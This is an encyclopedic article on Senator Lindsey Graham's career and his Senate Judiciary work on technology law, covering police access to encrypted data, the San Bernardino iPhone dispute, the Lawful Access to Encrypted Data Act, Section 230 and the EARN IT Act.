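# Lindsey Graham: career and role in Senate oversight of technology

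## From military lawyer to committee chair, 1982–2026

Lindsey Graham (1955–2026) was an American military lawyer and Republican politician who represented South Carolina in the U.S. Senate from January 2003 until his death in July 2026. Obituaries such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sen. Lindsey Graham, Trump critic turned ally and foreign policy hawk, dies* (2026) focused on foreign policy and on his turn from critic to supporter of President Donald Trump. Graham also worked for years on technology law, mostly from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles courts, criminal law, antitrust and judicial nominations. Three ideas recur in that work: that police with a warrant should be able to read encrypted data, that people should be able to sue online platforms over what users post, and that the largest technology companies should need a federal licence to operate.

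### Law, the Air Force and the House

Graham earned a law degree from the University of South Carolina in 1981 and joined the Air Force the following year as a judge advocate, or military lawyer. He first defended accused troops. In 1984, while he was representing a pilot charged with using marijuana, *60 Minutes* featured him in an episode that exposed faults in the Air Force's drug testing. The Air Force posted him to Germany that year, where, according to Fortune's *Trump stunned by sudden death of rival turned ally Lindsey Graham* (2026), he became its chief prosecutor in Europe.

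Biographies give different years for Graham's departure from active duty. Voteview's *GRAHAM, Lindsey O. (1955-)*, which reproduces his entry in the official Biographical Directory of Congress, gives 1988. His Senate office gave 1989, after six and a half years of service. An older official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Senator Lindsey Graham (R-SC)*, dates his entry into private practice to 1988 and his departure from the Air Force to 1989, so he had probably begun civilian work before his formal release. Sources also differ on his birth date. Voteview gives 9 July 1955 and Fortune gives 19 July, but Fortune also reported that he was 71 when he died on 11 July 2026, which is possible only with the earlier date.

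Back in South Carolina, Graham practised law privately and worked as assistant county attorney for Oconee County (1988–1992) and city attorney for the town of Central (1990–1994). He continued to serve part-time in the military, in the Air National Guard until 1995 and then in the Air Force Reserve. During the 1991 Gulf War he served at a base in South Carolina, briefing pilots on the law of armed conflict. As a senator, he did short tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, advising on the detention of prisoners, and received a Bronze Star in 2014. He also held a reserve post as a military judge, but in 2006 the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ruled that he could not properly sit in that role while he was a senator. He retired from the Reserve as a colonel in June 2015.

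Graham entered politics in 1992, when he won a seat in the state house. Two years later he won a seat in the US House of Representatives, becoming the first Republican to hold his district since 1877. He drew national attention during the impeachment of President Bill Clinton in 1998. He sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which drew up four charges, and voted for three of them. He was the only Republican on the committee to oppose any. The full House approved two, and Graham became one of the "managers" who presented the case at the Senate trial, where Clinton was acquitted. In 2002 Graham won the Senate seat of Strom Thurmond, who was retiring. He was re-elected in 2008, 2014 and 2020.

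### What a committee and its chair can do

The Senate refers most new bills to a committee, usually the one that handles the bill's main subject. Most go no further, since every committee receives many more bills than it can work through. The choice among them falls mainly to the chair, who always comes from the majority party and decides which bills and issues get a hearing or a markup. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls this the chief agenda-setting authority.

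At a hearing, senators question invited witnesses in public. The U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* distinguishes hearings on proposed laws, on how the executive branch carries out existing laws, on alleged wrongdoing, and on presidential nominees. At a markup, committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Committees seldom hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass. A bill can go to markup without a hearing, and even a famous hearing may not lead to a bill.

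When witnesses or companies do not cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* from Graham's time as chair, the chair needed either a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party, to issue one. The rules also let any member delay a bill for a week. If someone objected to ending debate, the chair needed twelve votes to end it, including at least one from the minority. No bill could leave the committee unless a majority of members were physically present.

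A ranking member has much less power than the chair, and can question witnesses and negotiate the text of bills but cannot schedule anything. If the ranking member withholds consent to a subpoena, the majority must put it to a vote, which it will normally win if its members vote together. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 118th Congress* (2023), a law firm's guide, lists the same subpoena rule for 2023 to 2025, when Graham was the ranking member.

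Subcommittees cover part of a committee's field. Their chairs can hold hearings and draw attention to a problem, but a subcommittee cannot send a bill to the full Senate, and on Judiciary the chair of the full committee normally decided which matters a subcommittee received. Bills that the full committee approves go on a list, but the Senate never takes up many of them, and ending debate on the floor usually requires the votes of three-fifths of senators, normally 60.

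### Graham's committee posts

Measured against those powers, Graham controlled the agenda for technology legislation for only about two years.

| Dates | Post | Influence on technology law |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Chair, Judiciary's Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism | Could hold hearings within the subcommittee's field |
| January 2019 – February 2021 | Chair, Judiciary Committee | Chose the hearings and markups |
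| February 2021 – January 2023 | Ranking member, Budget Committee | None from the post itself |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | Ranking member, Judiciary Committee | Questioned witnesses and negotiated |
| January 2025 – July 2026 | Chair, Budget Committee | None from the post itself; kept a seat on Judiciary |

The subcommittee mattered more than its rank suggests. In 2012 the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the panel's duties, which included the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and, well down a list otherwise about prisons, drugs and terrorism, "oversight of encryption policies". Graham was then one of its minority members. Republicans won the Senate in the 2014 elections, and Graham was the subcommittee's chairman by 27 January 2015, according to his Senate office's press release *Graham, Grassley Demand Answers About Extradition of al-Qaeda Members to U.S* (2015). That summer the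 subcommittee scheduled a hearing on modernising cybercrime law, but then postponed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) still listed him as the subcommittee's chairman three years later.

Graham was able to become chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee because Chuck Grassley of Iowa left the post for the Finance Committee, whose chair was retiring. When Grassley announced the move in November 2018, Roll Call's *Chuck Grassley Opts for Finance Chairmanship* (2018) named Graham as his likely successor. Graham had to give up his subcommittee chair, because Republican party rules bar the chair of a major committee from also chairing a subcommittee. On taking over, he told the committee's press office that confirming conservative judges would be among his top priorities, and the announcement did not mention technology.

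When Democrats gained control of the Senate in early 2021, Grassley returned as Judiciary's senior Republican and Graham went to Budget. They later exchanged posts twice because of a term limit. Republicans allow a senator six years as chair or ranking member of a committee, according to a guide on the Federation of American Scientists website, and Grassley's career suggests that the party counts the two roles separately. The dates in *Grassley Resumes Judiciary Committee Chairmanship*, from his Senate office, show that he had served six years as ranking member by January 2023, so Graham replaced him. But Grassley had served only four years as chair. When Republicans won back the majority for 2025, he claimed the remaining two, and Graham became chair of Budget instead. McDaniel (2026), in *Sen. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, Trump ally and foreign policy hawk*, recounts how Graham, as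 Budget chair, steered Trump's 2025 tax package through the Senate against unanimous Democratic opposition.

### Why technology companies came before Judiciary

Senate rules list the subjects assigned to each committee. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* lists eighteen for the Judiciary Committee, including civil liberties, federal courts, civil and criminal proceedings, patents and copyrights, and "protection of trade and commerce against unlawful restraints and monopolies". The list does not include computers or the internet. Communications as such belong to the Commerce Committee, which has also held many technology hearings.

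The Judiciary Committee's claim to oversee technology companies came from the legal disputes they got into. The encryption hearings dealt with a question of criminal procedure, raised when a phone maker cannot unlock a suspect's device for the police. Whether a victim can sue a social network is a question of civil procedure, which led to the platform hearings and the bills on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over their users' posts. The companies' market power raised questions of antitrust law. Graham also sat on the antitrust subcommittee, which the Judiciary Committee gave oversight of competition enforcement at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. His later bill with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, to create a technology regulator would have drawn on the same body of law.

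Referral depends on a bill's predominant subject, so the form of a proposal affects which committee handles it. A bill that exposes companies to lawsuits or prosecution has a good chance of going to Judiciary, while one that sets technical standards for communications networks would more likely go to Commerce. Liability was the most readily available policy tool for Graham, a former prosecutor with a senior seat on Judiciary.

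### Bargains and reversals

Colleagues of both parties said Graham would fight them in the morning and look for a deal in the afternoon. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired Judiciary while Graham was its ranking member, called him an indispensable member of every Senate "gang", as quoted in Jewish Insider's *Lindsey Graham’s sudden death leaves his legislative priorities in limbo* (2026). In Senate slang, a gang is an informal bipartisan group that negotiates a compromise among its members, then tries to persuade everyone else to support it.

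After Republicans badly lost the 2012 presidential election, Graham telephoned Chuck Schumer, a leading Democrat, and proposed "getting the band back together", Newsday reports. With John McCain, Graham's closest ally in the Senate, they formed a group of eight senators. The group's 2013 immigration bill passed the Senate, but the House never voted on it. Graham did not regain his standing among Republicans opposed to immigration.

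He kept making such arrangements as chair. In June 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Democrats were dismayed by his support for Trump but still brought him bills. Two of them, Sheldon Whitehouse and Richard Blumenthal, were working with him on a measure to make hacking a voting system a crime. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lindsey Graham’s Wild-Card Judge History Is Likely to Return* (2023), he was also among the most consistent Republican supporters of President Joe Biden's judicial nominees.

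Graham's handling of Supreme Court vacancies gave critics their best evidence that his positions did not last. When a seat opened in February 2016, during President Barack Obama's last year in office, Senate Republicans refused to consider Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland. Graham supported the refusal and said the next president should also fill any vacancy that arose in the last year of a Republican president's first term. He invited Democrats to hold him to that. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, less than seven weeks before the election. Graham, by then chair of the Judiciary Committee, held hearings for Amy Coney Barrett in October, and the Senate confirmed her eight days before the election.

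Graham argued in his defence that Democrats had changed the terms in 2018 by their treatment of Brett Kavanaugh, a Trump nominee accused of sexual misconduct. His remarks at the time partly support this. "There's the process before Kavanaugh and the process after Kavanaugh," he warned in September 2018, according to Roll Call, adding that he would remember the episode if he became chair. But in early October, after the Kavanaugh hearing, he repeated his promise to wait for the next election, so the hearing alone cannot explain why he dropped it.

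His dealings with Trump followed a similar course. In 2015, as a rival for the Republican presidential nomination, he called Trump a "race-baiting, xenophobic religious bigot", but from 2017 he regularly golfed with Trump and was one of his most reliable defenders. He broke with Trump over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and by 2022 was telling Republicans that they could not move forward without Trump. According to Newsday, the reconciliation damaged Graham's credibility with some would-be partners, although senators of both parties still went to him to learn what the president was thinking.

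### The 2026 election

Graham sought a fifth term with Trump's endorsement and won the Republican primary on 9 June 2026 with 57 per cent of the vote against five opponents. He died in Washington on the evening of 11 July. In a preliminary report, the city's medical examiner attributed his death to a tear in the aorta. Ballotpedia's *Lindsay Graham is the fifth U.S. Senator to die during a re-election* (2026) also lists him as the fourth senator since 2013 to die in office. Republicans lost their nominee less than four months before the general election.

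Governor Henry McMaster appointed Graham's sister, Darline Graham, to the seat on 13 July, and she took the oath the next day, according to her Senate office. She was a vocational rehabilitation counsellor who had served on the state's Commission for the Blind. She then entered the special primary to replace her brother on the ballot and won it in a runoff. On 3 November Annie Andrews, a Democratic paediatrician, defeated her by 51.1 per cent to 46.6, which most observers considered an upset.

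## Police access to encrypted data

Lawful access is the ability of police with a warrant to read data that a company has encrypted. It is hardest to provide when the company itself cannot decrypt the data. A modern smartphone, for example, encrypts its data with a key that depends on the owner's passcode, which the manufacturer does not have. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, so the company carrying it cannot read it. Police can therefore have a valid warrant, and even the phone itself, and still be unable to read the data.

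Graham changed his mind twice about whether police should have access to encrypted data. He supported access in late 2015 and early 2016, voiced doubts in March 2016, and by December 2019 was threatening Apple and Facebook with legislation.

### Phone records and data stored abroad

Graham also took part in two other surveillance debates that are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2013 the public learned that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Graham was "glad" about the collection. The Associated Press' *GOP senator defends phone records collection* (2013) quotes him telling reporters, "If we don't do it, we're crazy." At a hearing the same day, he said he was a Verizon customer and did not mind the NSA having his number.

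The NSA gathered these records in bulk, mostly from people not suspected of anything, and searched them for links between US phone numbers and known terrorist groups. It had no encryption to overcome. Lawful access, by contrast, starts with a warrant for a particular search, and police usually want the content of messages and files. Congress ended the bulk programme in June 2015 by passing the USA Freedom Act. Graham opposed the act but missed the final vote. In *Lindsey Graham*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Carroll (2015) rated Graham's claim that the act would make phone records less private as false.

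The other debate concerned data that a company could read but stored in another country. A federal appeals court had ruled that a US warrant could not force Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland. On 24 May 2017, Graham's Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism held a hearing on the problem, at which Brad Wiegmann testified for the Justice Department (Wiegmann, 2017). In February 2018, Graham was one of four senators, two from each party, who introduced the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act (U.S. Congress, 2018). Under the bill, an order would cover all data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the company stored it (Lawfare, 2018). Congress passed the bill in March 2018 as part of a spending package, but it passed none of Graham's proposals on encryption. The bill's lead sponsor, Orrin Hatch, thanked Graham for his "tireless efforts" (Office of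 Senator Coons, 2018).

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. That month Graham complained on Fox News that terrorists could communicate in ways that even a court order could not reach. "That has to change," he said, as Elmer-DeWitt (2016) recounts in *Apple vs. FBI*.

The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers, but the phone would erase its contents after ten wrong passcode guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance", according to PBS's *Sen. Dianne Feinstein calls on Apple to obey court order* (2016). Apple would have had to write special software that let the FBI keep guessing, as Geller explains in *U.S. attorney general defends fight against Apple over terrorist's iPhone*. Apple refused, arguing the order would set a dangerous precedent.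 Graham sided with the FBI two days later. "To Tim Cook and Apple, cooperate with the FBI," he said in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Senator Lindsey Graham Finally Talks To Tech Experts* (2016).

Three weeks later, on 9 March, Attorney General Loretta Lynch testified before the Judiciary Committee, and Graham questioned her sceptically. Grabien's *Lynch* is a rough transcript of the exchange. He asked whether she would back Apple if China demanded a key to every iPhone there. Lynch replied that the government was not asking for a key but wanted Apple to remove the feature that erased the phone, after which the FBI would have to find its own way in. Graham then asked whether she would support the same request from the Chinese government, and she declined to give an opinion.

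Graham also objected that unlocking one iPhone would not stop terrorists from using other encrypted products, and that a Swiss company might win customers by promising that no government could break into its phones. Lynch said that for her department the issue was a criminal investigation and the need for evidence. Graham answered that it was "just not so simple". "I was all with you until I actually started getting briefed," he told her, referring to briefings from people in the intelligence agencies. He had come to worry about the precedent and about damage to national security. He ended by inviting any colleague who felt strongly to write a bill, but said he doubted many would.

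The courts never settled the question, because the Justice Department dropped its case against Apple after the FBI reportedly paid a private firm $900,000 to unlock the phone. The Manhattan district attorney, Vance (2019), cites that figure in *Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety*.

### The December 2019 hearing

By 2019 Facebook had become as much a target as Apple. In March its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans to extend end-to-end encryption across the company's messaging services. In October Attorney General William Barr and his British and Australian counterparts asked Zuckerberg to halt the plan. According to Axios' *Senators turn up encryption heat on Apple, Facebook* (2019), Facebook refused in a letter that became public on 10 December, the day the Judiciary Committee held a hearing on encryption.

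Graham, now the committee's chair, said he appreciated that nobody could hack into his phone or read his texts. But he would not accept a world in which child abusers "have a safe haven", according to iMore's *U.S. Senators threaten Apple with regulations over data encryption*. He told the two companies to find a way to give police access, or "we're going to do it for you". If they had not found an acceptable method within a year, he said, "we will impose our will on you". Nextgov's *Senators warn on encryption* (2019) and the EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes such laws, both reported this warning. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's senior Democrat, also told the companies that finding a solution was their responsibility.

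Hackett (2019), in *What Senators Ignore When They Threaten Encryption*, noted that Graham had apparently reversed his 2016 change of position. Neither Hackett's report nor the announcement of the bill Graham introduced six months later includes an explanation from him. Several things had changed in the meantime, but none of them proves why he reversed his position.

Hackett observed that the Justice Department had stressed terrorism in 2016 and now stressed the sexual exploitation of children. Graham's language changed in the same way. His point that terrorists could switch to another product also carried less weight against Facebook, whose systems were producing a very large share of the leads. Vance told the committee that Facebook had made 16.8 million reports of child sexual exploitation in 2018. Britain's National Crime Agency credited such reports with more than 2,500 arrests. Facebook's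 encryption plan, which threatened to cut off most of these reports, did not exist in 2016.

The legal setting was also different. In 2016 the Justice Department was asking a court to create a new duty for Apple under an old and very general statute. Graham's closing invitation suggests that he thought Congress should decide the matter, which is consistent with his later bill. But his worries about China's demands and Swiss competitors apply equally to an act of Congress, so the change of method cannot explain the whole reversal. The most direct evidence of why he changed his position would be a record of what the intelligence agencies told him in 2016 and of anything different he was told later.

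### The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act

On 23 June 2020 Graham introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act with fellow Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham, Cotton, Blackburn Introduce Balanced Solution to Bolster National Security* that police should be able to retrieve the information once they had court authorisation.

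The bill would have required device makers and service providers to help police access encrypted data whenever their help would aid in carrying out a warrant. The attorney general could also have ordered a company to report whether it could comply with such warrants and, if not, how long it would need before it could. The order could not have dictated a technical method. The company could have challenged the order in federal court, and the government would have paid the reasonable costs of complying with it. Inside Global Tech's *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act Introduced* (2020), a law firm's summary, notes that the bill covered both data at rest, such as photos stored on a phone, and data in motion, such as messages being sent. The bill applied to national security investigations as well as criminal ones.

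The sponsors called encryption vital and said they objected only to the "warrant-proof" kind. Pfefferkorn (2020), in *There's Now an Even Worse Anti-Encryption Bill Than EARN IT*, saw the bill as an outright ban on end-to-end encryption by service providers. (The EARN IT Act was a separate Graham bill on platforms' legal immunity, which critics also considered a threat to encryption.) The two sides disagreed less about the bill's practical effect than their language suggested, because a company that must be able to decrypt a message on demand cannot offer a service in which only the sender and recipient can read it. In its announcement, the committee promised "an end to warrant-proof encryption in devices, platforms, and systems".

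Barr endorsed the bill, and a companion version appeared in the House in July. Neither advanced. The Senate referred Graham's bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4051* (2020) lists no later action. Graham chaired that committee for the rest of the Congress, so Democrats could not have kept the bill from getting a markup. But it would have needed Democratic votes to pass the full Senate, and it had no Democratic sponsor, though Democrats had supported its aim in December. The bill died when the Congress ended in January 2021, a few weeks after Graham's deadline for the companies.

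### The argument over lawful access

The case for a law like Graham's assumes that serious crimes leave evidence in encrypted data, that police with a warrant should be able to get that evidence, and that companies can provide access without unacceptable risk to everyone else.

The claim about evidence is well supported. Vance's office received about 1,600 mobile devices a year, almost half of them made by Apple. The share of Apple devices that arrived locked had risen from 60 per cent in 2014 to 82 per cent, or more than 600 a year. Over half of the devices came from investigations of violent crime. Smaller forces had backlogs too, including 70 locked devices at the sheriff's office in Charleston County, in Graham's state. Phones could also clear people. In one Manhattan case, data from an encrypted phone showed that two defendants were not at a gang assault where eyewitnesses had placed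 them.

These figures measure how often police encounter encryption, not how many cases they lose because of it. Vance's office opened roughly half of the phones on which it used paid hacking tools, and some of its most striking examples, including the conviction of a babysitter who had abused children, came from phones it had opened. The FBI also got into the phone in the Pensacola case, which Graham's committee listed first among its examples. The phone belonged to a gunman who had killed three people at a Florida naval base in December 2019. The FBI took more than four months to open it and found evidence of links to al-Qaeda. The committee had a better example in a 2015 attack in Garland, Texas. One of the attackers had exchanged more than 100 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, and five years later the FBI still could not read them.

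Some opponents conclude that the government should improve its own skills rather than weaken everyone's protection. A witness at a March 2016 House hearing urged Congress to help police "develop twenty-first century capabilities", according to MacRumors' *At Congressional Hearing Apple Says 'The World is Watching' iPhone Unlocking Battle* (2016). Vance replied that hacking tools are too expensive for most local forces and can take months or years to work, while prosecutors face strict time limits. He also did not regard online backups as a substitute, because Apple gave users only five gigabytes of free storage when its newest phones held at least 64, and a suspect could turn backups off.

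The two sides often address different questions about warrants. Vance argued that under centuries of American law nobody's property is beyond the reach of a search warrant, and that Apple and Google had overturned this on their own authority when they redesigned their phones in 2014. Most opponents accept that police may search a phone, but deny that a manufacturer must design every phone so that the search will succeed. Vance's best precedent was a federal law that requires telephone companies to build in a means of wiretapping, which shows that Congress can impose a design for the sake of investigations. However, a telephone company can listen to the calls it carries, while a company offering end-to-end encryption has no readable copy of its users' messages to hand over.

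The argument depends on the premise about risk. To open any phone on demand, a manufacturer must keep a key or tool that works on all of them, and anyone who steals it or forces the company to use it can open them too. In *Statement of Erik Neuenschwander* (2019), Apple's director of user privacy told Graham's committee that the company knew of no way to give access "only for the good guys". He said Apple also tried to hold as little customer data as it could, so that a hacker or corrupt employee inside its network would find nothing to take. *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act Weakens Encryption, Undermines Public Safety* (2020), from the privacy group EPIC, made the same objection to the 2020 bill.

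Vance had a good answer for phones. Until 2014 Apple routinely extracted data from locked iPhones when police had a warrant, and in 2016 its general counsel told Congress that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had ever compromised the process. This is evidence that a company can guard such a capability for several years. It is weaker evidence about the future, since a tool that opens every modern phone would attract more determined thieves. It also does not address Graham's 2016 worry that foreign governments would demand the same service.

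The answer hardly applies to messages, because Apple's old process dealt only with phones that police already had, and Vance did not claim otherwise. He asked Congress for a law limited to data at rest, which he called the middle ground. He predicted that companies could redesign their products safely, but admitted that he was "not a technologist". Graham's bill also covered data in motion, which went further than its strongest law-enforcement witness had asked. The bill offered a prize to anyone who could invent a method of lawful access that preserved privacy and security, which suggests that the sponsors did not yet have one.

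## Legal immunity for online platforms and the right to sue

A few months before he introduced the encryption bill, Graham proposed letting victims of child sexual abuse sue the platforms that carried images of it. Most such lawsuits fail because of Section 230, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996. Over six years, Graham tried to narrow, rewrite and repeal Section 230, for reasons that were not always consistent.

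Section 230 gives online services two protections. They are generally not liable for information that someone else provides, though they remain responsible for material they develop themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). They are also not liable for removing material they consider objectionable, provided they act in good faith. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling on the online service Prodigy. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them, which made it safer for companies to remove nothing.

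### One image under three sets of rules

Suppose a user uploads an image of child sexual abuse to a social network, and the image keeps circulating for months after the victim's family reports it. The victim can sue the user, but the user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the victim also sues the platform.

Under present law, the platform would probably get the case dismissed early because someone else provided the picture. Stanford CIS (2020), a law school research centre, notes that the immunity also bars prosecutions under state law. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law, so the Justice Department could prosecute a company that knowingly distributed the image. The victim's lawyers might instead argue that the platform's own design caused the harm, for example by recommending children's accounts to strangers. The Congressional Research Service found that courts have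 reached mixed results on such claims.

Graham's EARN IT Act, as his committee amended it in 2020, would have removed platforms' immunity from claims under federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so the case could have gone ahead. The victim would still have had to prove what the particular law required, often that the company knew about the image. The family's reports would have been the best evidence of that.

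Full repeal would also allow claims under general law, such as negligence, and let people sue if they were harmed by other kinds of posts. The First Amendment, which does not protect CSAM, would still block some claims over a platform's decisions about other people's speech, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to protect platforms less than Section 230 does.

| Legal action | Present law | EARN IT Act (July 2020 text) | Full repeal |
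|---|---|---|---|
| Victim sues the user who posted the image | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Federal prosecutors charge the platform | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Victim sues the platform under CSAM laws | Usually barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| State prosecutors charge the platform under CSAM laws | Usually barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Someone sues the platform over a defamatory post | Usually barred | Usually barred | Allowed, within First Amendment limits |

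### Too much removal, too little, and no day in court

Graham combined three complaints about online platforms. Many Republicans said that platforms removed too much political speech, especially from conservatives. Parents, police and senators of both parties said that platforms removed too little abuse. Graham also objected that people harmed by the platforms could not sue the companies. A company that risks a lawsuit over what it leaves up has a reason to remove more, so addressing the complaint about abuse is likely to worsen the complaint about political speech. The parties could agree more easily on a right to sue, because each could imagine plaintiffs it would support.

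On 31 October 2017 Graham's Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism questioned lawyers from Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. The platforms had removed too little, but lawsuits offered no obvious remedy, because few of the posts had an identifiable victim. Graham later backed the Honest Ads Act, a disclosure bill that would have made large platforms keep a public record of political advertisements and their buyers, much as broadcasters must. In 2019, after John McCain's death, Graham replaced him as the bill's Republican sponsor, but Congress never passed it.

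Zuckerberg testified before the Judiciary and Commerce committees in April 2018, after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Graham asked him to name his biggest competitor, and Zuckerberg listed several companies that overlapped with parts of Facebook's business. Graham said that a driver unhappy with a Ford could buy a Chevrolet, and asked what the equivalent was for someone unhappy with Facebook. He then asked whether Zuckerberg thought he had a monopoly. "It certainly doesn't feel like that to me," Zuckerberg replied. Although the exchange was about competition, it bears on the right to sue. If users have nowhere else to go, a company loses little by treating them badly, so they need some other way to hold it to account.

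By the autumn of 2020 Graham was concentrating on political speech. In September he and two other Republicans, Roger Wicker and Marsha Blackburn, sponsored the Online Freedom and Viewpoint Diversity Act. Section 230 protects a service that removes material it considers "otherwise objectionable". The bill would have replaced that phrase with a short list of categories, such as the promotion of terrorism or self-harm, and required the company to have an objectively reasonable belief that the material belonged in one of them. Graham put similar language into a second bill, the Online Content Policy Modernization Act, later that month. Neither became law. Even if one had, a user whose post a platform removed would have struggled to win in court, because the First Amendment restrains only governments and users agree to terms of service that allow removal.

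In October Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, and Facebook limited its spread. On 22 October the Judiciary Committee's Republicans authorised subpoenas for Zuckerberg and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, while Democrats boycotted the meeting. Both men agreed to appear voluntarily. At the hearing on 17 November, two weeks after the election, Graham asked why companies that did not consider themselves newspapers had "editorial control over the New York Post". Dorsey said blocking the story had been a mistake, which Twitter had corrected within a day. Several Democrats complained instead that the platforms had left up false claims about the election.

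On 31 January 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the chief executives of Discord, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X about child exploitation. Political speech hardly came up. Bereaved parents sat in the audience. Graham spoke about the son of Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina state legislator, who had killed himself after a blackmailer on Instagram threatened him over sexual images. "You have blood on your hands," Graham told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. He then asked Discord's Jason Citron about a series of bills that the committee had approved. Citron did not commit to supporting one of them, the EARN IT Act.

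### The EARN IT Act

NCOSE, which campaigns against sexual exploitation, traces the EARN IT Act to a July 2019 Judiciary Committee hearing that the group helped organise. Graham and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the first version on 5 March 2020. It would have required companies to earn their immunity, hence the name.

Goldman (2020) explains in *The EARN IT Act Partially Repeals Section 230* that platforms would have lost their immunity from civil claims and state prosecutions over CSAM within four years of the bill's passage. A company could have regained it by following best practices that a new national commission recommended and Congress approved, or by taking "reasonable measures" of its own on the same eleven topics. Following the official practices would have given a company more certainty, because one that relied on its own measures might have had to convince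 a court afterward that they were reasonable.

Graham and Blumenthal rewrote the bill just before the markup on 2 July. Critics at New America, a think tank, objected that the overhaul appeared only the night before. The new text made the best practices voluntary and no longer tied immunity to them. Instead, platforms would have lost their immunity for CSAM, with no way to earn it back. The sponsors also dropped a clause that would have exposed companies to lawsuits for "recklessly" providing a service that others used to distribute the material, according to The Hill's *Senate panel advances bill targeting online child sexual abuse*. "My goal is not to destroy these companies," Graham told the committee, which approved the bill 22 to 0.

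Observers disagreed about whether the rewrite weakened or strengthened the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Guts Tech’s Liability Shield on Child Abuse Content* quotes Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, who called the loss of enforceable best practices "a big win for the industry". Technology groups told the same reporters that the new version exposed them to broader liability. Both had a point, because the government would no longer have pressed companies to adopt particular safeguards, but companies with excellent safeguards would have had no more immunity than negligent ones.

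Graham and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in January 2022 and again in April 2023. The committee sent it to the full Senate without opposition both times, but it went no further. The earlier version had reached the Senate's list of pending bills on 20 July 2020, and LegiScan's *US SB3398* shows no later action.

All three versions of the bill failed without being defeated in a recorded vote. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had co-written Section 230, opposed this one, so passing it would have taken days of floor time. Neither Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate in 2020, nor Chuck Schumer, who led it during the later attempts, provided that time. The bill may also have had less support than its unanimous committee votes suggested. Few senators want to vote against a bill on child abuse, and those with doubts could let it out of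 committee expecting it to change or stall later.

### Objections to the bill

The original text of the EARN IT Act did not mention encryption. Opponents feared that the commission, headed by the attorney general, would recommend that companies search all messages for child sexual abuse material. A service such as WhatsApp could not do that without giving up end-to-end encryption, and would have risked losing its immunity if it kept the encryption. Graham gave opponents grounds for suspicion when he introduced his lawful access bill nine days before the markup.

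The sponsors answered by making the best practices voluntary. The committee also adopted an amendment from Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, that would have protected companies from liability for using end-to-end encryption. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that the bill would still let states attack encryption through their own laws. Leahy's amendment would have blocked the most direct way to do that, but the sponsors weakened it in the 2022 version. Encryption still could not have been an independent basis for liability, but courts could have considered it as evidence. A plaintiff might have argued, for example, that a company encrypted its messages to avoid learning about abuse. Blumenthal defended the change by saying that a blanket exemption would give companies a "get out of jail free card". The encryption objection is therefore stronger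 against the 2022 and 2023 bills than against the one the committee approved in 2020.

Another objection was that platforms would remove lawful speech to protect themselves, because leaving up one illegal image may lead to a lawsuit, while deleting a lawful one usually does them little harm. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, warned that the amended bill would harm LGBTQ people, sex workers and protesters. In 2018, when Congress removed part of the immunity for sex trafficking, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section rather than risk liability for some of the advertisements.

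The sponsors replied that their bill was much narrower. Blumenthal called it "narrowly crafted", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham, Blumenthal on Judiciary Committee’s Unanimous Approval of the EARN IT Act* stated that providers would be "treated like everyone else". This is a good answer for images that investigators have already identified, because software can match copies with few mistakes. It is less convincing for new images, where a platform must judge a stranger's age or whether a picture is sexual. The states' role added to the uncertainty. Wyden objected that any state could write its own rules for the internet. Yiota Souras, a lawyer at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, saw the involvement of state attorneys general as one of the bill's merits, because the federal government had been fighting alone.

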